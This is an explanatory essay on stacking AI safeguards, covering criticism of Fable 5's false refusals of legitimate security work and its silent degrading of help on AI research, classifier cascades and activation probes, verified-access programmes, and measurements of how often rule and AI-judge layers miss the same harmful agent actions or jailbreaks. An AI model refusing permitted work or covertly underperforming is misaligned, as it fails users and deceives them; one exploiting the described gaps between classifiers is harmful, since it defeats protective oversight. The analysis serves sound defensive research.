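Security professionals criticised Fable 5 in June 2026 because its safeguards stopped too much, whereas Sagan worried about safeguards that fail to stop an attack. The Italian news report *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) collected several of their comments. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, wrote that the model refused anything even remotely connected to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran at Tolmo, said that the safeguards seemed to react to keywords, so any vocabulary from the field triggered them. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they were still stricter than ideal.

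Suiche was judging from the outside. A classifier that takes context into account but has a wide safety margin could look much the same to someone whose harmless requests all fall inside that margin. Either way, legitimate users have requests wrongly flagged, some far more often than others. Suppose a classifier flags 0.4% of harmless requests, and 2% of harmless requests come from security professionals. If all the false alarms fall on those professionals, the classifier flags a fifth of their harmless requests. A low average rate can therefore hide a serious problem for one group. If that group finds and repairs security flaws, blocking its work could also make other people less safe.

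Some AI researchers objected instead because Fable 5's safeguards reduced the quality of help with certain requests related to advanced AI research without notifying the user. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work at the research institute AI2, called this unacceptable and hostile to science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described it as secret sabotage. Jeremy Howard, the head of Fast AI, warned of a growing gap in power between researchers inside the company and those outside. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and harms humanity overall. These objections to secrecy and concentrated power would apply even if the classifier never made a mistake.

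Another argument for fewer layers is that determined misusers will get the same help elsewhere, so the restrictions fall mainly on people who follow the rules. None of the critics Bai quotes makes this argument. Anthropic itself found that several weaker models could do the security work involved in the jailbreak Amazon reported, which gives the argument some support. But this finding shows only that the help was available elsewhere, not that a blocked attacker would seek it out.

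The complaints about false alarms also concern the breadth of the filters more than their number. One very broad classifier could have caused all the refusals Palmiotti described, in which case removing the other layers wouldn't have helped her. The number of layers still matters when any one layer can veto, because a stack is at least as strict as its strictest layer and each new layer can add its own safety margin.

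### The reply from reliability theory

*Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) analyses safety systems with two differently built channels, either of which can act alone. In one example, a protection system shuts down a reactor if one channel detects trouble from the temperature or the other detects it from the pressure. Such a system can't miss more dangers than the better channel would alone. The same applies to two classifiers when either can block on its own, so the practical questions are how much the second one adds and whether another improvement would achieve more for the same money.

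A second layer usually helps less than independence would predict, even if separate teams build the two layers without talking to each other, because both teams are more likely to fail on the hard cases. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and that two classifiers each miss 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall, so if their errors were independent across all requests, 1% of requests would get past both. But 3.25% get past both, even if the errors are independent within each group. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance in the probability of a miss across requests. The second classifier still removes about two-thirds of the misses.

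Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, extended this reasoning to deliberate attacks. They respond to the common objection that an attacker who can defeat one defense can also defeat an identical copy by proposing different defenses, with each new layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. If the two classifiers in the example were each weak on a different 10% of harmful requests, together they would miss 0.75%, less than if their failures were independent.

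Instead of adding a layer, a company could spend the money on improving the one it already has. Littlewood and colleagues found no general rule for choosing between these options. In one experiment with multiple versions of a program, the more reliable versions seemed to gain more from being combined. In another, combining versions helped less under conditions where each version was more reliable on its own. The researchers also knew of no practical way to judge how much two channels' failures overlap, except extensive testing of the whole system.

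In this theory, a second layer with a veto can't increase the miss rate as long as adding it leaves everything else unchanged. Sagan's warnings are compatible with the theory because they concern cases where something else does change. An exploding engine damages the other engines, an extra guard may make colleagues less careful, and overconfident managers expose the system to greater danger.

Adding a layer can still increase false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In the earlier example of a million requests, each extra catch came with about 110 more false alarms. If both layers tend to miss the same harmful requests, as in the first version of that example, the second layer catches only about 68 more of them instead of 90. Each extra catch then comes with nearly 150 more false alarms, unless the layers' false alarms also overlap more than they would by chance.

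## The case for arranging layers differently

In the earlier examples, each extra catch came with 110 to 150 false alarms because the second layer could block any request. If the second layer reads only what the first has flagged, and its decision is final, it removes false alarms instead of adding them. People who want to rearrange the layers therefore think the number of layers matters less than which traffic each one reads, what it may decide, and whether the provider knows who is asking.

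### A cheap check before a costly one

In a cascade, a small, fast check scores how suspicious each request looks. Requests that score below a threshold go straight through, while those above it go to a slower, more accurate check that decides whether to block them.

Suppose a million requests arrive and the first check flags 5% of them. The second check reviews those 50,000 and upholds 2% of the flags, so the system blocks 1,000 requests. The other 49,000 flagged requests get an answer after a short delay.

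If the first check costs *c*₁ per request, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost per request is:

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

If the first check uses a hundredth as much computation as the second, the cascade uses 6% of the computation needed to run the second check on everything, and most of that goes to the second check. If the first check uses a third as much as the second, the cascade uses 38%, most of it on the first check.

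The effect on false refusals is larger. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests are harmful and the first check flags 900 of them. If the first check could block on its own, it would refuse 49,100 harmless requests. If the second check's 1,000 blocks include all 900 of the harmful requests flagged, it refuses only 100 harmless ones, and the share of blocked requests that are harmful rises from under 2% to 90%.

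The other 100 harmful requests never reach the second check, so even a perfect second check couldn't stop them. A cascade is the confirmation rule applied in a fixed order, so an attacker needs to fool only one of the two checks, and the one that uses less compute is usually easier to fool.

Engineers compensate by setting the first check to flag far more requests than they want to block. In the earlier confirmation example, two checks that each missed 10% of harmful requests together missed 19%. If a lower threshold cuts the first check's misses to 2%, and the errors are independent, the cascade misses 11.8%, which is not much worse than the 10% the second check would miss if it ran on every request.

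### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic tested this design on one of its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began with further attacks on the company's first system, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The researchers found two families of attack that could get past it. Both exploited the separate checks, since a prompt can look harmless until the model starts to answer it and an answer can look harmless without the prompt.

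These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, since attackers could probably find versions that reduce its capabilities less.

A single *exchange classifier* replaced the two classifiers. It reads the prompt, then checks the growing answer in batches of tokens with the prompt still in view. It was the same type of classifier that had read prompts before, with no special training for the new job. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair because it was larger than the old answer classifier.

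Anthropic then paid people to attack each system. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found 13 such attacks on the old pair in 695,000 attempts and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four attacks on the old pair drew answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The single exchange classifier therefore seems to have done better than the old pair, in which each layer saw only half the exchange.

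To reduce cost, the researchers put a classifier about a third the size of the main one in front of it. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, since an updated second-stage classifier had already cut the cost threefold. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

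### Reading the model's own activations

The small classifier still read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost. The researchers replaced it with a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that works on the answering model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

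*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

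The training method averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't get an answer flagged. It also gave the most weight to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and a probe that learned to flag the opening would also flag innocent conversations that begin the same way.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a separate classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. These false positives would be a serious defect in a layer that can block on its own, but they matter much less in one that only triggers a second check. OpenAI's first check for Astra looks for a sensitive topic, while Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges directly.

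In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. When its score crosses a threshold, the Haiku classifier also reads the exchange, and the system adds the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In tests, the combination worked better than either alone, probably because the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers.

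In December 2025, Anthropic ran this version in shadow mode on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. For every million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, close to the worked example above.

| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
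|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is the clearest result. If the old pair still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the first paper, the new system would add less than 1%.

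The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the old pair had a rate of only 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All these figures include correct refusals, so none is a false-refusal rate.

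The robustness result is encouraging but rests on only 14 successful attacks, 13 on the old pair and one on the final system. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, the attacks would probably have split about 11 to 3, but a split of 13 to 1 or better would still happen by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and half the test questions between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models. However, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions.

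The test programme also showed that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, the kind of failure that worries supporters of fewer layers. No arrangement of classifiers would solve this problem.

### Looser safeguards for verified users

Since harmless and harmful research can look the same, even an ideal classifier can't always tell them apart. But the provider may be able to find out who is asking and set different thresholds for different people.

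Verification helps because it separates groups with different base rates of harmful requests. In the earlier example, a layer had a precision of only 8% when one request in a thousand was harmful. Suppose that among vetted security professionals only one request in 100,000 is harmful. Only about one in every 1,100 of the same layer's flags would be correct, and the rest would interrupt people with good reasons to ask. The provider can loosen the layer for these professionals and keep it strict for everybody else.

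Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, divides access into three tiers. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers that spring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members of its AI security club*.

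| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming software flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses, writing code that exploits flaws | Two weeks, currently longer |
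| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled research on flaws | None given |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Individuals seeking Defense Access show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they meet certain security standards. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

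Safeguards still apply to approved users. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion and attacks that cause physical damage at every tier, and in September it told an approved member by email that it would keep blocking ransomware development. Members can use a separate form to report blocks they consider mistaken. At OpenAI, a user has to switch Daybreak on for a request, and Blue approval alone doesn't loosen the safeguards on Astra; the user's organisation needs Red for that.

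Neither company's guide to its programme gives the number of applicants or the share accepted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many legitimate professionals the programmes reach, which is probably the most important fact about them.

Access in biology is much narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the company was developing the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, said the program was still invitation-only in early September. It also notes that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a scientist without an invitation could use the model but not get its full help with biology.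 OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

### What verified users give up

Looser safeguards on each request usually come with more scrutiny afterwards. Some companies with confidential code or client data have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps none of their traffic. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form in use in April 2026, excluded these companies from the cyber programme. By July, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* let them join if they set up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

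Under the October rules, retention is still the default because Anthropic uses the data to look for misuse, but an organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can now keep it for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that leaves the data in cloud storage the customer controls, and *Made with Fable 5.1* promises that this system will give customers the same privacy as zero retention. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak, so joining Daybreak doesn't give a customer a zero-retention agreement. Customers who have one must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

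Anthropic also requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this, so most Bedrock customers can't join. Verification thus replaces some blocking with later monitoring and depends on that monitoring working.

### Delay, identity checks and small teams

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a blog post by a senior product engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line repair, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to wait several working days, show his passport and give up any data-retention exemption, with no assurance of approval. He used GLM 5.3 instead, an open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download), which confirmed the flaw and helped him repair it.

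His complaint about data retention is too sweeping, because there is an exception for internal work. Anthropic also tells customers that they don't need verification to review code or patch known problems. If that is right, the block was either a false alarm or a response to a step beyond patching, such as testing whether the flaw could be exploited. Neither explanation would have helped him much at the time. A two-day review is quick for a company that does security work every week but slow for someone who needs one answer that afternoon.

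He also argues that criminals don't apply for approval and instead use models without safeguards. OpenAI concedes part of this. Its *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk enough, together with its other safeguards, for it to offer riskier capabilities to more defenders. The reply has some force, because a provider that couldn't verify anyone might well keep the strict safeguards for everybody, but it doesn't help people whom the checks wrongly reject.

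One such person may be the security researcher who posted *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* on OpenAI's forum. The researcher reported that Anthropic had verified them at once, but OpenAI's programme refused even though its outside identity service had reported success, and support staff had no way to escalate the case. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another post, describes a user who lost access when a paid plan lapsed and couldn't verify again after resubscribing. Nobody has checked these accounts, but OpenAI's rules make such cases hard to resolve because support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical error of its own removed some Blue members' access. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would be readmitted.

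Individuals and small teams are at a disadvantage even when the checks work properly. An independent researcher can join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but can't apply for either company's tier for offensive work, however experienced they are. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic lets a small testing firm without the usual credentials qualify for Red Team Access, but only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and those who qualify only for a lower tier get that one while they wait. Applicants who test systems for clients need a further approval, because the basic one covers only their own organisation's work.

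### Stolen and borrowed accounts

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because fewer safeguards apply to it. It could also make an attack harder to notice, since requests that would be strange from an unknown customer are normal from a security firm.

Both companies respond by making these accounts harder to take over. OpenAI requires individual members to pass government identification and know-your-customer checks and to sign in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to comply. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them in December. For the higher tiers, it also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.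 In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

These measures make it harder for small teams to qualify, and they can't stop someone who passes the checks by deceiving the provider. In September 2026, Anthropic published five case studies of users who got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of research that could have supported biological weapons (McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). An approved employee could also turn against an employer, like the traitor among Sagan's guards. Seat limits reduce the number of people who have the chance, but the provider still depends on retained data and on reviewers who notice when activity on a trusted account changes.

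## Whether layers make different mistakes

Stacking safeguards works best when each layer catches what the others miss. Designers often assume that layers that look different will do this, since a list of forbidden patterns and a language model seem unlikely to share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this assumption throughout the security literature on language models, but found no measurements that tested it for any pair of safeguards. Their study and Yang's now provide some.

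### How overlap changes the miss rate

Suppose one layer misses a share *p*₁ of harmful requests and another misses *p*₂. The share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the layers err independently, the formula reduces to the product *p*₁*p*₂, the figure that the case for adding layers relies on. The rest of the formula corrects for overlap. In it, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the layers' misses. To calculate it, a researcher marks each harmful request 1 if the first layer missed it and 0 if that layer caught it, does the same for the second layer, and correlates the two lists. If ρ is zero, knowing that one layer missed a request doesn't help predict whether the other did. If ρ is positive, the layers miss the same requests more often than they would by chance. If it is negative, each tends to catch what the other misses.

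The square root comes from the definition of correlation. The correlation ρ is the actual joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂, divided by the product of the two layers' standard deviations. If misses are recorded as ones and catches as zeros, a layer with miss rate *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Substituting this and rearranging gives the formula.

For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, the results are:

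| ρ | Requests that both layers miss | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The earlier pair of classifiers that struggled with the same hard requests had a ρ of 0.25.

Whether overlapping errors help or hurt depends on how the layers are combined. Under an any-layer veto, a designer wants layers that miss different harmful requests but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. Under confirmation, which includes cascades, the system blocks a request only if every layer flags it, so the designer wants the opposite. In that setup, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests miss 19% together if their misses are independent, but only 14.5% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5. Overlapping false alarms, however, block more harmless requests.

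Correlations can also be misleadingly low when one layer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose one layer misses 1% of harmful requests and another misses 10%. Even if the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, ρ is only about 0.30, because the better layer catches most of the requests that the weaker one misses.

### Rules and AI judges

An AI agent with the right tools can delete a company's database or publish a password in a single step, so developers often check each action before it runs. Yang measured how much these checks overlap, using 1,119 labeled agent actions. According to the labels, a check should block 560 of them, allow 379, and only warn about the other 180, which Yang left out of the error rates.

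One layer was a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that the software searched for in the proposed action. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and answered "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". They were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, though for nearly half the Opus batches the service supplied the older Opus 4.8 instead. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

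If "review" counts as a catch, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. The rules missed slightly more.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, Haiku caught 30 and the rules caught 52, even though the rules were less accurate than Haiku on their own. By the formula above, the misses of Haiku and Opus had a correlation of 0.43. The correlations for the six possible pairs of judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and all were too strong to plausibly be due to chance. The correlations between the rules and each of the four judges were all within about 0.04 of zero.

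Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang added a DeepSeek model and tested it on 431 of the harmful actions. Its misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another.

The overlap may exist partly because some actions are hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimated how hard each action was from how often other layers got it wrong, and found that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the measure of difficulty and how "review" was counted. Disguised commands did not seem to be the cause, since pairs of judges jointly missed them less often than plain ones. It is plausible that similar training gives the judges a common blind spot, but the study can't show this because the rest of the overlap remains unexplained.

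Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar overlap in a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

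*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With *k* = 9 models and an average ρ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. As *k* grows, the formula levels off at 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A safeguard stack with a veto has one advantage over such a panel, because weak judges can't outvote a good one that has detected a danger.

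### How many layers a pair is worth

Yang also expresses overlap as a number of layers, using a method that suits vetoes better than votes. The method finds how many independent layers with equal miss rates would let through as much as the real stack does. Yang calls this number the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*.

Let *g* be the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂). If *n* independent layers each missed a share *g*, together they would miss *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate *P* and taking logarithms gives:

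*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Haiku and Opus each have a miss rate of 0.105, so *g* is also 0.105. Their joint miss rate is 0.052, so *n* is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. By this measure, the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, *g* is 0.119 and *P* is 0.0125, so *n* is about 2.1. This is slightly above two because both missed the same case slightly less often than independence predicted.

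With "review" counted as a miss, any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. The three Anthropic judges were worth about 1.5, and adding GPT-5.5 raised this to only 1.65. If all the layers were equally accurate, four judges would therefore give less protection than the rules and a single judge.

Real layers differ in accuracy, which the measure leaves out by design. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions count as two full layers, but together they still let a quarter of those actions through. The rule layer missed 53% on a set of cloud-computing and infrastructure actions that its rules weren't written for, compared with about 6% on the other two sets. It could still roughly halve a judge's misses on that set, but it was far less useful there than one would expect from the overall figures.

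The measure can also overstate the value of a pair with very different miss rates. If one layer misses 1% and the other 10%, and the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, the weaker layer adds nothing. The formula still gives 1.33, because *g* lies between the two miss rates. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair. On the cloud actions, the rules and Haiku came to 1.76 layers, only 0.18 above their minimum of 1.58.

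The difference between rules and judges held when Yang repeated the experiment with fixed model versions, including Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 5. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, but pairs of judges still came to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers and pairs of rules to between 1.9 and 2.2. The result was weaker on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rule pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though they still overlapped less than the judge pairs.

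Yang also tried to show that the rules and judges were independent, using a test and threshold chosen beforehand, but none of the pairs passed. The data are compatible with both independence and moderate overlap. The study also had no attackers who adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it.

### A more accurate layer that adds nothing

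Developers usually measure a layer's accuracy on its own. Yang found that this accuracy didn't predict how much the layer added to a stack.

The clearest example is a package of extra rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang put the rules behind any three of the four judges, they caught the same additional actions with or without the package. Almost every action the package newly caught was an easy case that all four judges already caught.

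Yang compared several possible additions to each group of three judges, counting "review" as a miss. The original rules caught between 17 and 28 harmful actions that the three judges had let through, depending on the group. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught two or three that each group had missed. The package of cloud rules caught none of the actions the judges had missed, but a company that chose its next layer by accuracy alone would have ranked it far above the blocklist.

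This is only one package, and most of its new catches came from a single set of actions, so it doesn't show that extra rules are generally useless. But it shows why a company should test a proposed layer on the harmful requests that its present stack misses. If the stack misses 20 requests in a test set, a layer that catches ten of them is a better addition than one that catches 500 others but none of the 20.

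### Whether "review" counts as a catch

The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" on 47 harmful actions, far more than any other layer. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it is unknown how many of these actions a person would have stopped. GPT-5.5 looked like the most accurate and most independent judge when these answers were counted as catches, but lost both advantages when they were counted as misses.

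| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it adds to the three Anthropic judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| Layers that it and one other judge are worth | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

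Yang reports these five conclusions as reversed, though some changed more in strength than in direction. The last row covers only one of the three sets of actions, and on the cloud actions the rules lost this advantage because they missed so much.

The low correlations in the middle column understate how much the misses overlap. With "review" counted as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only eight actions, and Haiku missed six of those eight. Haiku also missed 53 others, so the correlation was only 0.25. With such different totals, it could not have exceeded about 0.35.

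Such a judge's referrals stop harmful actions only if the system blocks each referred action until someone reviews it. Blocking also delays the harmless actions that the judge refers.

### Different misses and different false alarms

Yang has much less evidence about false alarms. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions. These six were innocent commands that looked like attempts to steal data or probe a system. If either could veto an action, the pair would block 28 harmless actions, slightly fewer than the 33 or so expected if their false alarms were independent. The other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules.

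If this pattern holds more generally, the layer that catches the most additional harm may also add the most false alarms. A layer that works differently from the others catches harm they miss, but it also flags harmless actions they would have allowed. A near-copy of an existing judge adds few new catches and few new false alarms. However, six shared false alarms are far too few to establish the pattern, and Yang presents them only as an observation about one model.

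The number of false alarms also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged six of the 379 harmless actions (2%) in an older set of results and 76 (20%) in the repeat with fixed versions. The recorded model version was the same, but the instructions, batch sizes and method of delivering the tasks differed. This makes it hard to predict how many false alarms this judge would add.

### Seven safeguards around one model

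Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks rather than agent actions, and their attacker adapted to each safeguard. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023. The table shows how often the study's main automated attack succeeded against each safeguard alone, and how many of 100 harmless prompts got no answer.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
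|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model rates as very improbable | 72% | 8 |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 8 |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies activations from early in the model | 75% | 15 |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activations from the middle of the model | 73% | 26 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes refusal likelier | 75% | 39 |
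| Perturbation aggregator | Garbles several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses | 65% | 20 |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate model | 3% | 26 |

Only the guard model did much against this attack. The others had very little protection to contribute, which makes their overlap harder to interpret.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that two safeguards can "fail together" in three senses. Both might be vulnerable on the same harmful *request*, even if the attacker needs a different wording for each. Both might let through the same *prompt*, word for word. Or an attacker might get past the whole *assembled stack*. Only the same-prompt sense fits the correlation formula, and none of the three reliably predicts the others. For example, an attacker who gets past each safeguard separately, using a different wording of the same request, hasn't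 shown that either wording works on both, or that anyone could get past the two combined.

For the same-request comparison, the researchers attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and checked whether the requests that succeeded against one also succeeded against another. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which let too few requests through for a meaningful comparison. On their own, these correlations would be evidence that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

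But the researchers also ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguards, and requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this average, and the repeated runs themselves differed by up to 0.094. The model answers some harmful requests more readily than others, so any two weak safeguards will appear to fail together. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

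For this reason, they could not attribute the correlation to which mechanisms were paired. Even the two probes, which read the same model and learned from the same examples, were not clearly more correlated than the repeated runs. A stack of quite different safeguards might therefore have shown the same pattern, but this doesn't show that the safeguards were independent.

The comparison, which tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, could also be misleading. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.00 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Each also had a correlation of 1.00 with the unprotected model. Without that baseline, a researcher might conclude that the two safeguards had the same blind spot, when neither had any effect in this test.

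Finally, they attacked the assembled stack. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attacks. Combining the results of separate tests had predicted 47%, and the best of the six alone let through 65%, so the stack achieved less than half of the predicted improvement over the best safeguard. None of the four two-layer stacks they tried let through fewer attacks than its stronger layer alone. The full stack, including the guard model, let through 2%, which was not measurably different from the 3% that the guard model let through alone.

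Even the guard model's result depended on the attack. A second automated attack got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in one test and none in another. Overlap measured against one attacker may therefore be a poor guide to overlap against the next, which also limits how far Yang's results apply once attackers adapt.

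### Refusals that no safeguard causes alone

When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, so the full stack would be expected to refuse those 60. When Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled the stack, it refused all 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

If the members' refusals had been independent, the individual tests would have predicted 81 refusals. Overlap reduced the number to 60, but part of that overlap comes from the model itself. Vicuna refused eight of the prompts without any safeguards, and those eight are probably in every member's count. Counting them only once lowers the independent prediction to about 68. By this estimate, the safeguards' own refusals overlapped only modestly, and the assembled stack refused many more prompts than the individual tests could explain.

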